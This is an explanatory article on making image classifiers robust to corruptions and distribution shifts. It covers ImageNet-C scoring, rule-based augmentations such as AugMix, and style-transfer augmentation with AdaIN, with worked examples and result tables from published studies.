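# Generated and Style-Transferred Image Corruptions for Training Robust Image Classifiers

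## Why image classifiers fail when images look different

An image classifier is a program that labels what an image shows, such as "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Much of the research on them uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually test a network on new images from the same source as its training data, and call the share it labels correctly its clean accuracy. When the images a network is used on differ from its training images, which is called a distribution shift, accuracy can fall sharply, even if a person would have no trouble with the new images. One remedy is to make the training images more varied by repainting them in the style of other pictures, distorting them with a second network, or generating new ones.

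Noise is a simple case of distribution shift. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had people and three ImageNet-trained networks sort the same pictures into 16 everyday categories. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. People and networks did about equally well on pictures with small color changes. As the researchers added more random noise to every pixel, the networks' accuracy dropped much faster than people's. One network, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture with strong noise as a bottle.

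### Simulated and natural shifts

A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur or fog, that leaves its correct label the same. Applying corruptions to existing test images with a program produces a simulated shift. A natural shift occurs in real images that nobody has altered. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call simulated shifts "synthetic" and list several natural ones in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set, collected to reproduce the first. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Video is another source of natural shift, because a classifier may change its answer between neighboring frames that look alike to a person.

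Simulated shifts are convenient because researchers can define them exactly and apply them to any image, but classifiers in use also encounter natural shifts. Classifiers lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, even though people score about as well on it as on the original test set, so the difficulty of the new images can't explain the drop. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to simulated shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. A gain on simulated corruptions is therefore weak evidence of a gain on natural shifts, and the two need separate tests.

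### ImageNet-C and its score

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the simulated test that later work has relied on most. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
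- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Where possible, the corruption varies from image to image, so no two fog clouds are the same. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same approach to the CIFAR test sets, which contain 32 by 32 pixel images in 10 or 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet-C applies it to a reduced version of ImageNet. Many comparisons of training methods use only these smaller sets because training on small images takes little compute.

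Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would let the hardest corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early and much weaker network. For a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the model's error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

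Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error rates on fog are 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 from the mildest severity to the worst, which sum to 3.0. If AlexNet's error rates on fog sum to 4.0, the model's corruption error for fog is 100 × 3.0 / 4.0 = 75. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, the network used in most of the ImageNet experiments, scored 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, which means that it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it mislabelled 76.7% of the images. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports 80.6 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error, so a method's mCE is best compared with the baseline from the same study. On the CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet versions, researchers mostly report corruption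 accuracy, the share of corrupted images that a model labels correctly.

A model can also get a low mCE by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. If the invented model above has a clean error of 0.24 and AlexNet has one of 0.44, subtracting the clean error at each of the five severities leaves 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 for the model and 4.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 for AlexNet. Fog lowers both networks' accuracy by the same amount, and the newer one does better in fog only because its clean accuracy is higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the score built from these differences the relative mCE. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet, and they concluded that several years of better network designs had barely changed robustness itself.

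Networks tested on ImageNet-C should not be trained on its 15 corruptions. The benchmark is meant to estimate how well a network would handle corruptions its designer did not foresee, and training on the test corruptions inflates that estimate. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on other distortions, ask researchers to state any overlap, and supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and color saturation) for tuning. This rule is easy to apply when the training set is ImageNet. When a model is trained on images scraped from the web, it is hard to tell how many foggy, blurred or compressed pictures were in the training data. *LAION-C* (2025) is a newer benchmark for such web-scale models.

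### Why one training corruption is seldom enough

Data augmentation means making new training images from existing ones in ways that probably keep the label. For example, a person can still recognize what an image shows after it is rotated by a few degrees (Müller and Hutter, 2021, *TrivialAugment*). Random flips and small shifts are routine in training, but on their own they leave a network with poor robustness (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021, *AugMax*). An obvious next step is to add the expected corruption to the training images, such as noise if the camera is noisy.

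Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Every network beat people on its own distortion, often by a wide margin, but the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises scored 11 to 14% on the noise left out. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

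Later work showed that this result depends on how strong the noise is. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise than their own experiments did. They continued training a pretrained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half the images in each batch, and tuned the strength of the noise. This beat almost every earlier method on ImageNet-C. A refined version, in which a small second network is trained to find the noise that most reduces the classifier's accuracy, did even better and also improved robustness to corruptions other than noise.

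Training on a single corruption can help with others, but the help is uneven. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation based on spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Low frequencies in an image are its broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are its fine detail. Natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread across all frequencies, so relative to the image the noise mainly disturbs fine detail. A network trained on this noise learns to rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies, which helps against noise and many kinds of blur. But fog and low contrast act mostly on low frequencies, so the same training makes the network worse at handling them.

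Frequency alone does not seem to explain why classifiers struggle with low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues tested this by training on "fog noise", random noise whose strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C's fog images fell from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst severity and from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest. Matching a corruption's average statistics evidently does not reproduce its appearance.

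Training augmentations seem to help most against corruptions that look similar to them. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun et al., 2021) measured how close training augmentations were to test corruptions in an image feature space, and found that closeness correlated strongly with performance. It then tested recent augmentation methods on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and robustness dropped markedly. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) reports a milder case of the same pattern, in which adding noise to patches of the training images improved robustness mostly to noise corruptions. Nobody can list every corruption in advance, so researchers usually try to make the training images vary in as many ways as possible. This is the main argument for style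 transfer and generated images, which can change an image in ways that are hard to write as a formula.

### Texture, shape and shortcuts

A second argument is that networks rely more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Elephant skin is a texture, and so is a dense row of bottles, although a single bottle is not. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

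A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Yin and colleagues cite an artificial example, a set of handwritten digits in which the position of one pixel reveals the label. A network can score very well on such data by finding the pixel, but it does badly once the pixel is gone. Texture is a less clear-cut case because fur is real evidence of an animal. It becomes a shortcut only when the network depends on it and snow, blur or painting removes it.

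Training on ImageNet does little to make a network use more than texture. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, which process only small patches and cannot relate distant parts of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training adjusts a network only to reduce its errors on the training images. If local texture already gives the right answer for most of them, few errors remain that would train the network to recognize whole shapes. Yin and colleagues found that networks can use even less obvious cues, with some reaching 50% accuracy on ImageNet from fine patterns almost invisible to people.

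This reasoning led to Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every image has the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicts the label. It also led to a test that uses images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape filled with elephant skin. A network trained on stylized images may become robust because it relies less on texture, or only because its training images were more varied.

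### The rule-based methods to beat

Style transfer and image generators need a second neural network to make the training images, which takes extra computing time. They are worth using only if they beat methods that use fixed image operations, or improve results when combined with them. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) calls these two families model-guided and rule-based augmentation. AugMix and TrivialAugment are rule-based methods often used for comparison.

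AugMix starts from simple operations such as rotation and posterizing, which reduces the number of color levels. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and cutout operations from the set, because these might overlap with ImageNet-C. For each image the method builds three chains of one to three random operations and runs the original image through each. It blends the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to one, and then blends that mixture with the original image $x$, using a random weight $m$ between zero and one:

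$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

Blending keeps the image recognizable, whereas one long chain of operations can degrade it badly. AugMix makes two blended versions of every image and adds a term to the training objective that penalizes the network when its predictions differ across the original and the two versions. This term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far several probability distributions lie from their average.

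On ImageNet, AugMix cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, adding AugMix's components one at a time lowered error from 26.9% with standard training to 17.0% with random operations, 13.1% with blending, and 11.2% with the consistency term. Most of the gain therefore came from more varied training images, which is consistent with the case for broader training corruptions.

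TrivialAugment is simpler still and needs no tuning. For each image, it randomly picks one of 14 operations and a strength, then applies the operation. Müller and Hutter designed it to improve accuracy on clean images, and it raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 77.2% to 78.1%. They did not test it on corruptions, but Siedel and colleagues did, using small images and one mid-sized network. Their baseline already included random crops and flips.

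| Training method | CIFAR-10: clean / corrupted | CIFAR-100: clean / corrupted | Tiny ImageNet: clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.6 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 48.1 | 62.0 / 24.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 96.8 / 87.1 | 81.9 / 65.0 | 68.0 / 39.6 |
| AugMix | 95.8 / 86.6 | 78.8 / 63.0 | 62.4 / 36.1 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Siedel and colleagues; "corrupted" is the average over the 15 standard corruptions.*

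TrivialAugment does best on all three datasets, but its list includes brightness and contrast, two of the corruptions in the test, so the comparison with AugMix is not quite fair. The overlap probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because TrivialAugment also led on all three datasets when tested on corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike the standard ones, though by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. Combining TrivialAugment with random erasing (blanking out part of the image) and patches of noise raised the results further, to 91.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 71.2% on CIFAR-100-C. Given these results, beating only the untreated baseline is very little evidence that a generated training corruption is useful.

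To test such a corruption, researchers first make the altered images, choosing how strong and varied they should be and checking that the labels still hold. They then train a classifier on a mix of altered and ordinary images and, for comparison, train another using a rule-based method with the same network and training budget. Next, they test which cues the classifier uses, because a better score alone doesn't show whether it has stopped relying on a shortcut. Finally, they test it on natural shifts and on collections such as ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, toys and embroideries, to look for effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what its accuracy on clean images would predict.

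## Making and choosing style-transferred training images

Stylization gives an image the colors and textures of another image but keeps its own layout and outlines. A stylized photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but brushstrokes may replace the fur. The photograph is the content image, and the picture that supplies the colors and textures, often a painting, is the style image.

Early neural style transfer was too slow for making training data. The method Gatys and colleagues published in 2016 adjusts an image's pixels over hundreds of small steps until its texture statistics resemble those of a painting. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, timed it at about 14 seconds for a 256-by-256-pixel image. At that speed, one graphics card would need more than six months to stylize ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The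 fastest networks in Huang and Belongie's comparison could apply only one style or a fixed set of 32. Chen and Schmidt's earlier method accepted any style but took about 0.4 seconds per image. Huang and Belongie's own method also accepts any style and takes 0.027 seconds per image, or about nine hours for all of ImageNet. It has become the usual way to stylize training images.

### How AdaIN repaints an image

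The method has an encoder, an exchange of statistics called adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), and a decoder. The encoder is the early part of VGG-19, a network trained to classify ImageNet images. It turns the content image and the style image into stacks of number grids called channels. The values in each channel show how strongly one visual pattern, such as a certain kind of brushstroke, appears at each position in the image.

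AdaIN then adjusts every channel of the content image so that its mean and standard deviation equal those of the same channel in the style image. With $x$ for a channel of the content image and $y$ for the matching channel of the style image, the formula is

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the channel. The decoder, a network that reverses the encoder, turns the adjusted channels back into an image.

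Suppose a channel of the content image has only four positions, with values 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is about 2.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the same channel in the style image has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, AdaIN multiplies these numbers by 1 and adds 10, which gives about 8.66, 9.55, 10.45 and 11.34.

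The position that had the highest value still has it, and the gaps between the values have kept their proportions, so the layout of the photograph survives. The new mean and standard deviation come from the painting. Because they summarize the whole grid, they describe the painting's overall texture and not where anything is. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects one kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high mean in that channel, so the adjusted channel also gets a high mean, and the strokes appear in the decoded image.

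A strength parameter, $\alpha$, controls how far the image moves toward the new style. It blends the original and adjusted channels before decoding. With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the decoder, $c$ for the content image and $s$ for the style image, the output is

$$T(c, s, \alpha) = g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s))\big)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the output is roughly the original photograph, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has the full style. In the example, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ averages each old value with its new one, which gives about 4.83, 6.28, 7.72 and 9.17. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is about 1.62, both halfway between the photograph's and the painting's.

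Only the decoder needs training, and it needs to be trained only once. Huang and Belongie trained it on about 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings, using a loss with two terms. The first term measures how much the encoding of the output image differs from the channels that AdaIN produced. The second measures how much the output's channel means and standard deviations, taken at four depths of VGG-19, differ from the painting's. After training on so many pairs of photographs and paintings, the decoder also works for paintings outside its training set.

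### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet using AdaIN at full strength ($\alpha = 1.0$). They stylized each ImageNet image once, using one random painting from Painter by Numbers, a Kaggle collection of 79,434 paintings, so each photograph has the same style every time it appears in training. They chose AdaIN partly for its speed. They also wanted to use a different stylization method from the one behind their test images with conflicting shape and texture, so that a network could not do better on the test by learning one method's artifacts.

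To check that local texture no longer predicted the label, they trained BagNets, which are networks restricted to small patches, on the stylized images. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet's top-five accuracy fell to 10.0%, from 70.0% on ordinary images. Accuracy was 29.3% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels and 48.9% with 33 by 33. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, about 14 points less than on ordinary images. Stylized images are therefore somewhat harder for any network, but accuracy falls far more for networks that cannot relate distant parts of the image.

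Skills learned on stylized images carry over to photographs much better than the reverse. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images had a top-five accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet, while one trained on ordinary images managed 16.4% on the stylized set. Geirhos and colleagues then compared four ways of training ResNet-50:

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error (mCE) |
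|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.72 | 73.8 |

*Results from Geirhos and colleagues; clean accuracy counts only the top prediction, and lower mCE is better.*

Training on stylized images alone lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and did not reduce mCE. Training on ordinary and stylized images together reduced mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. Further training on ordinary images restored the clean accuracy but raised mCE to 73.8, reversing more than half of the improvement. No network in the table has both the best clean accuracy and the best robustness.

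The small rise in clean accuracy, from 76.13% to 76.72%, is weak evidence that stylization improves accuracy. The networks trained on stylized images started from one already trained on ImageNet, so the last network in the table had far more training than the baseline. That network had a larger advantage as the basis for an object detector, scoring 75.1 against the baseline's 70.7 on a standard detection measure.

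Training only on stylized images can make a network worse at classifying blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues tested such a network against noise, low contrast and several other distortions, and it beat the ordinary network on almost all of them. The exception was low-pass filtering, which blurs the image by removing fine detail. They suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. The ImageNet-C scores fit this explanation. With stylized images alone, the corruption error rose from 74.7 to 88.8 for defocus blur and from 79.9 to 90.9 for zoom blur, while all three noise errors fell. Adding ordinary images to the training set removed most of the problem. The defocus blur error fell to 69.6, and results were better than with ordinary images alone on 13 of the 15 corruptions and slightly worse on zoom blur and brightness.

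Joint training on Stylized-ImageNet cut mCE by 7.4 points, while AugMix cut it by 12.2 points in the AugMix paper. The comparison is rough because the baselines and training schedules differ, but it gives no reason to prefer stylization alone over a good rule-based method.

### Drawing new styles during training

Stylized-ImageNet gives each photograph one style before training, so the network never trains on the same photograph in two styles. Several later methods stylize images during training and give each photograph a new style each time it is used.

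Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues, in *Style Augmentation*, did this without using any style images during training. They started from a stylization network that first summarizes a painting as a list of 100 numbers, called a style embedding, and then repaints the photograph according to those numbers. They computed the embeddings of the paintings in Painter by Numbers and fitted a normal distribution to them, matching the mean of each number and how the numbers vary together. Drawing a random embedding from this distribution gives a plausible style that no painting in the collection has. The embedding for a photograph $c$ is

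$$z = \alpha\,z_{\text{random}} + (1-\alpha)\,P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the photograph's own style embedding. With $\alpha = 0$, the network repaints the photograph in the style it already has and changes little. Each image takes about 2 milliseconds, and in Jackson and colleagues' main setting the whole procedure lengthened training by 6%.

They tested it on the Office dataset, which shows 31 kinds of office objects in online product pictures, webcam images and photographs from a better camera. They trained on two of these sources and tested on the third, so the shift between training and test images was a natural one. For one network, InceptionV3, they also tried color jitter, which randomly changes hue, contrast, saturation and brightness. On webcam images, accuracy was 68.4% without augmentation, 72.6% with color jitter and 76.5% with random styles. On the better camera's photographs it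 was 72.1%, 85.0% and 89.3%, and on product pictures 15.2%, 18.5% and 21.5%. Random styles gave the highest accuracy on all three sources, but color jitter alone achieved between half and three quarters of the gain.

Across four networks and three choices of test source, a mix of seven ordinary augmentations, including flips, rotations, zooming and color changes, beat random styles in 8 of 12 cases. Using both gave the best result in all 12, often by a wide margin. For ResNet-50 tested on the better camera's photographs, accuracy was 48.8% without augmentation, 61.4% with random styles, 77.8% with the ordinary mix and 92.2% with both. Random styles seem to add something that the ordinary augmentations lack.

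Jackson and colleagues also point out that some of this benefit comes from the VGG network used to train their stylization network. VGG could already recognize objects, and the training rewarded changes that left its high-level features intact. The stylized images therefore pass on to the new classifier some of what VGG had learned about which changes do not matter. Rule-based methods do not draw on a trained network in this way, so a comparison on a small dataset may overstate the advantage of stylization.

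### Using other training images as styles

In *StyleAugment*, Chun and Park (2021) take styles from the training images themselves, so they don't need a collection of paintings. They use AdaIN to give each image the style of another randomly chosen image in its batch, the group of images that a network processes in one training step. The network trains on the original and stylized versions together, and each image keeps its own label after stylization.

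On a reduced ImageNet with nine broad classes and about 54,600 training images, a ResNet-18 trained this way was 93.8% accurate on clean images, compared with 90.8% for ordinary training and 88.4% for training on Stylized-ImageNet. On corrupted images it was 65.3% accurate, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training and 61.1% for Stylized-ImageNet. Chun and Park think photographs work better as style images because they differ less from the content images, so the transfer preserves more of the object.

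The results were less favorable on the full ImageNet. ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 36.2% to 43.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.8%. Chun and Park trained without the usual color changes, which were used to train the baseline network, and they suggest that this explains part of the drop. On CIFAR-10-C the gain was only 1.5 points. In tests by Siedel and colleagues, TrivialAugment and AugMix each gained about 15 points on CIFAR-10-C, although with a different network and baseline.

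*How to augment your ViTs?* (Umakantha, Semedo and colleagues, 2021) combined the same idea with two parts of AugMix. Its method, StyleAug, takes a style from the same batch, applies it with AdaIN, and blends the stylized image with the original pixel by pixel. The blending weight is random but stays close to one half, so the original outlines and details remain partly visible. The method makes two such versions of each image and adds AugMix's penalty for inconsistent predictions.

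They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size, training both on ImageNet from scratch. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer on. StyleAug with the penalty gave the transformer its best accuracy on both clean images and ImageNet-C, but the rule-based methods AugMix and RandAugment were better on both for ResNet-50. How well a stylization method compares with other augmentations may therefore depend on the type of network. The penalty helped the transformer with every augmentation, but its effect on ResNet-50 was mixed.

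### Changing feature statistics inside the classifier

The decoder is needed only if the output has to be an image. Since AdaIN is an operation on channels, researchers can apply it directly to the channels inside the classifier during training. They take two training images, swap or blend the channel means and standard deviations at some layer, and let the classifier continue from there with the first image's label. For a blending weight $\lambda$ between zero and one, the new channel is

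$$x' = \big(\lambda\,\sigma(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(y)\big)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \lambda\,\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu(y)$$

This is the same calculation as AdaIN with strength $\alpha = 1-\lambda$. In the worked example, $\lambda = 0.5$ again gives a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 1.62. MixStyle is a well-known method of this kind. Chun and Park describe it as mixing images from different domains, such as photographs and sketches, so that the network can handle new domains.

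In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues treat exchanging feature statistics between training images as roughly equivalent to stylizing photographs with other photographs. The exchange takes much less computation because it needs no encoder or decoder, but it produces no image, so nobody can check by eye whether the object is still recognizable. The statistics also come from the classifier's own channels, so the meaning of a given change shifts as the classifier trains.

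### How many styles, and which ones

Published methods have used anything from 8 styles to tens of thousands. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and kind of styles while keeping the rest of training the same. The task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of one label to the whole image. The networks were trained on street scenes from a video game and tested on three collections of real driving images, so the results concern a natural shift rather than simulated corruptions.

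The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels that belong to the class in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number that belong to it in either one. If a network marks 100 pixels as "bus", the real bus covers 100 pixels, and 50 of them coincide, the score for buses is 50 / 150, or 33%. The mIoU is the mean of the scores for all 19 classes.

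Eisenhardt and colleagues began with 15 painting styles and one stylized version of each image. This improved on training with unaltered images, but plain color distortion (random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) did about as well at almost no cost. Making three stylized versions of each image from the same 15 paintings helped somewhat. Drawing from 10,000 paintings, still with one version per image, helped most and clearly beat color distortion. They then added further changes to the large pool:

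| Training images | Average mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered game images | 23.12 ± 0.32 |
| Stylized, 10,000 paintings | 32.45 ± 0.28 |
| Stylized, with color distortion | 32.89 ± 0.35 |
| Stylized, with several styles per image | 32.92 ± 0.20 |
| Stylized, with unaltered images mixed in | 32.97 ± 0.47 |
| Stylized, with all three additions | 34.41 ± 0.45 |

*Results from Eisenhardt and colleagues for a ResNet-18, averaged over the three real test sets; the ranges are standard deviations over three training runs.*

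Stylization with the large pool accounts for over 80% of the total improvement. Each addition alone gave about half a point, little more than the variation between runs, but together they gave two points. Eisenhardt and colleagues call the full recipe StyleMixDG. It draws 80% of the training images from the stylized set and 20% from the original set.

With larger networks, color distortion alone still provided much of the gain for a ResNet-50, but less for a vision transformer of similar size. With the ResNet-50 and a different segmentation method, average mIoU was 31.46% without augmentation, 37.89% with color distortion alone and 40.68% with the full recipe, so color distortion provided about 70% of the gain. With the transformer, the figures were 35.14%, 36.45% and 40.00%, and color distortion provided little more than a quarter of the gain. Jackson and colleagues' experiments with color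 jitter also suggest that color changes provide much of the benefit for convolutional networks. Any test of stylization should therefore include a version with only color changes, because much of the apparent benefit of new textures may come from new colors.

Eisenhardt and colleagues also tested whether the paintings should have simple or complex textures. They sorted the paintings by how much of each was smooth and drew 10,000 from each of three levels of complexity. The scores were nearly identical, at 32.10%, 32.17% and 32.21%. An earlier study with 15 styles had suggested that complexity matters. Eisenhardt and colleagues think the effect of individual paintings averages out in a large pool, which is plausible, but they compared only large pools.

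Repainting the game images in the style of paintings worked better than using the style of the real driving images on which the network would be tested, even though the real images gave the network a preview of the test conditions. Styles taken from other game images worked nearly as well as paintings, but their results varied more between runs. Eisenhardt and colleagues conclude that a wide range of appearances matters more than a close match to the expected appearance.

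Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two tasks, naming the object in a picture and naming a material such as wood or fabric, and compared paintings with photographs as style images for three stylization methods. On the larger materials dataset, photographs worked as well as paintings and sometimes better. When the style images were limited to photographs of the same class as the content image, two of the three methods lost part of their benefit. Such pairs look more alike, so AdaIN has less to change. The third method's decoder was trained to imitate paintings, so it probably added a painted look whatever the style image was.

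These results are consistent with those on driving scenes if the benefit depends on the variety of styles. Photographs of many different objects or materials are varied enough to replace paintings, while street scenes all look rather similar. For a classifier with broad classes, the other training images are a reasonable source of styles, but paintings are safer when the training images all show the same kind of scene. The experiments on driving scenes used a single training set and did not test classification, so the exact numbers may not carry over to classifiers.

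### Real paintings compared with stylized photographs

A stylized photograph copies a painting's texture but not the painter's choices, such as showing an animal in detail and leaving the background vague. Lin and colleagues asked whether a classifier gains more from training on real paintings of the objects it has to recognize than on stylized photographs. For the main comparison, they made the stylized photographs with SACL, a method that trains a separate network for each artist. They tested the classifiers on corrupted photographs and on photographs from other collections, which differ in viewpoint, scale and lighting.

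| Training images | Materials: corrupted / other photos | Objects: corrupted / other photos |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 54.7 / 41.3 | 76.2 / 82.6 |
| With stylized photographs | 62.7 / 34.5 | 87.3 / 77.4 |
| With real paintings | 57.9 / 43.9 | 79.7 / 85.4 |
| With both | 61.5 / 41.5 | 87.3 / 83.5 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Lin and colleagues.*

Training on stylized photographs improved accuracy on corrupted images more than training on real paintings did, but it lowered accuracy on photographs from other collections by 5 to 7 points. Stylizing with AdaIN also lowered accuracy on those photographs, while real paintings improved accuracy on both kinds of images. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to repeated content. A photograph and its stylized copy share the same viewpoint and arrangement, so the network sees those details twice as often and may fit them too closely, whereas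 a painting adds a new scene.

Paintings might help only because they add labelled images of new scenes. To test this for corrupted images, Lin and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and replaced half the photographs with paintings. Accuracy still rose, from 54.7% to 56.3% for materials and from 76.2% to 79.4% for objects. Replacing half of the object photographs with line sketches lowered object accuracy to 73.9%, so not every kind of art helps. Paintings worked best when the network had separate final layers for photographs and paintings and shared only the earlier layers. With a single final layer, accuracy on uncorrupted photographs fell.

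The loss on other photographs conflicts with the gains Jackson and colleagues found on the Office dataset and with the gains on real driving scenes. The kind of shift may explain the difference. Game images and camera images of a street differ mainly in colors and textures, which stylization varies, while the photographs Lin and colleagues chose also differ in viewpoint and lighting. Their object test set also has only 350 photographs, so a 5-point loss is about 18 of them. Even so, the same loss appeared for materials, and a gain on ImageNet-C does not guarantee one on new photographs.

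Image decoders accidentally leave very fine patterns in their output that people cannot see. For SACL at least, much of the robustness to noise came from these patterns, which acted somewhat like added noise. Lin and colleagues filtered the finest detail out of the stylized photographs, without visibly changing them, and trained again. On materials, the stylized photographs had raised accuracy on noisy images from 43.7% to 61.9%, but the filtered ones raised it only to 45.8%. On objects, filtering removed about a third of the gain. Filtering hardly changed accuracy on blurred, weather-affected or digitally altered images.

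### How strongly to stylize, and how many images to leave alone

Stylizing more of the training data usually lowers clean accuracy but improves robustness. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* by stylizing only parts of each image. They scattered random points over a street photograph and assigned every pixel to its nearest point, which divides the image into irregular patches called Voronoi cells. They then gave each cell the style of a different painting with a set probability, and otherwise left it unchanged.

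With 16 cells per image, DeepLabV3+, a convolutional segmentation network, had a clean mIoU of 74.4% with no stylized cells, 71.9% with a quarter stylized, 71.1% with half, 66.2% with three quarters and 63.4% with all. Stylizing the first half of the cells lowered mIoU by about 3 points, and stylizing the second half lowered it by nearly 8 more. Robustness rose with the share of stylized cells, and networks trained on partly stylized images were already closer in robustness to those trained on fully stylized images than to the baseline. Stylizing about half of the image was therefore a good compromise.

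Hamscher and colleagues measure robustness as a network's average mIoU on corrupted images divided by its own clean mIoU. Full stylization with 16 cells nearly doubled this score, from 27.08 to 53.91. But a lower clean mIoU raises the score even if the network does no better on corrupted images. Multiplying each score by the network's clean mIoU gives an average mIoU on corrupted images of roughly 20% for the ordinary network and 34% for the stylized one, which is still a large improvement of about 70%.

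The best number of styles per image depended on the network. Giving the whole image a single style left DeepLabV3+ about as vulnerable to corruptions as ordinary training did, much as training on Stylized-ImageNet alone had failed to lower ResNet-50's mCE. DeepLabV3+ became more robust with more cells, up to 16. SegFormer, a transformer, did best with one or four styles per image. Styling an image took 0.16 seconds with one style and about 4 seconds with 16 cells, so Hamscher and colleagues made all the images before training.

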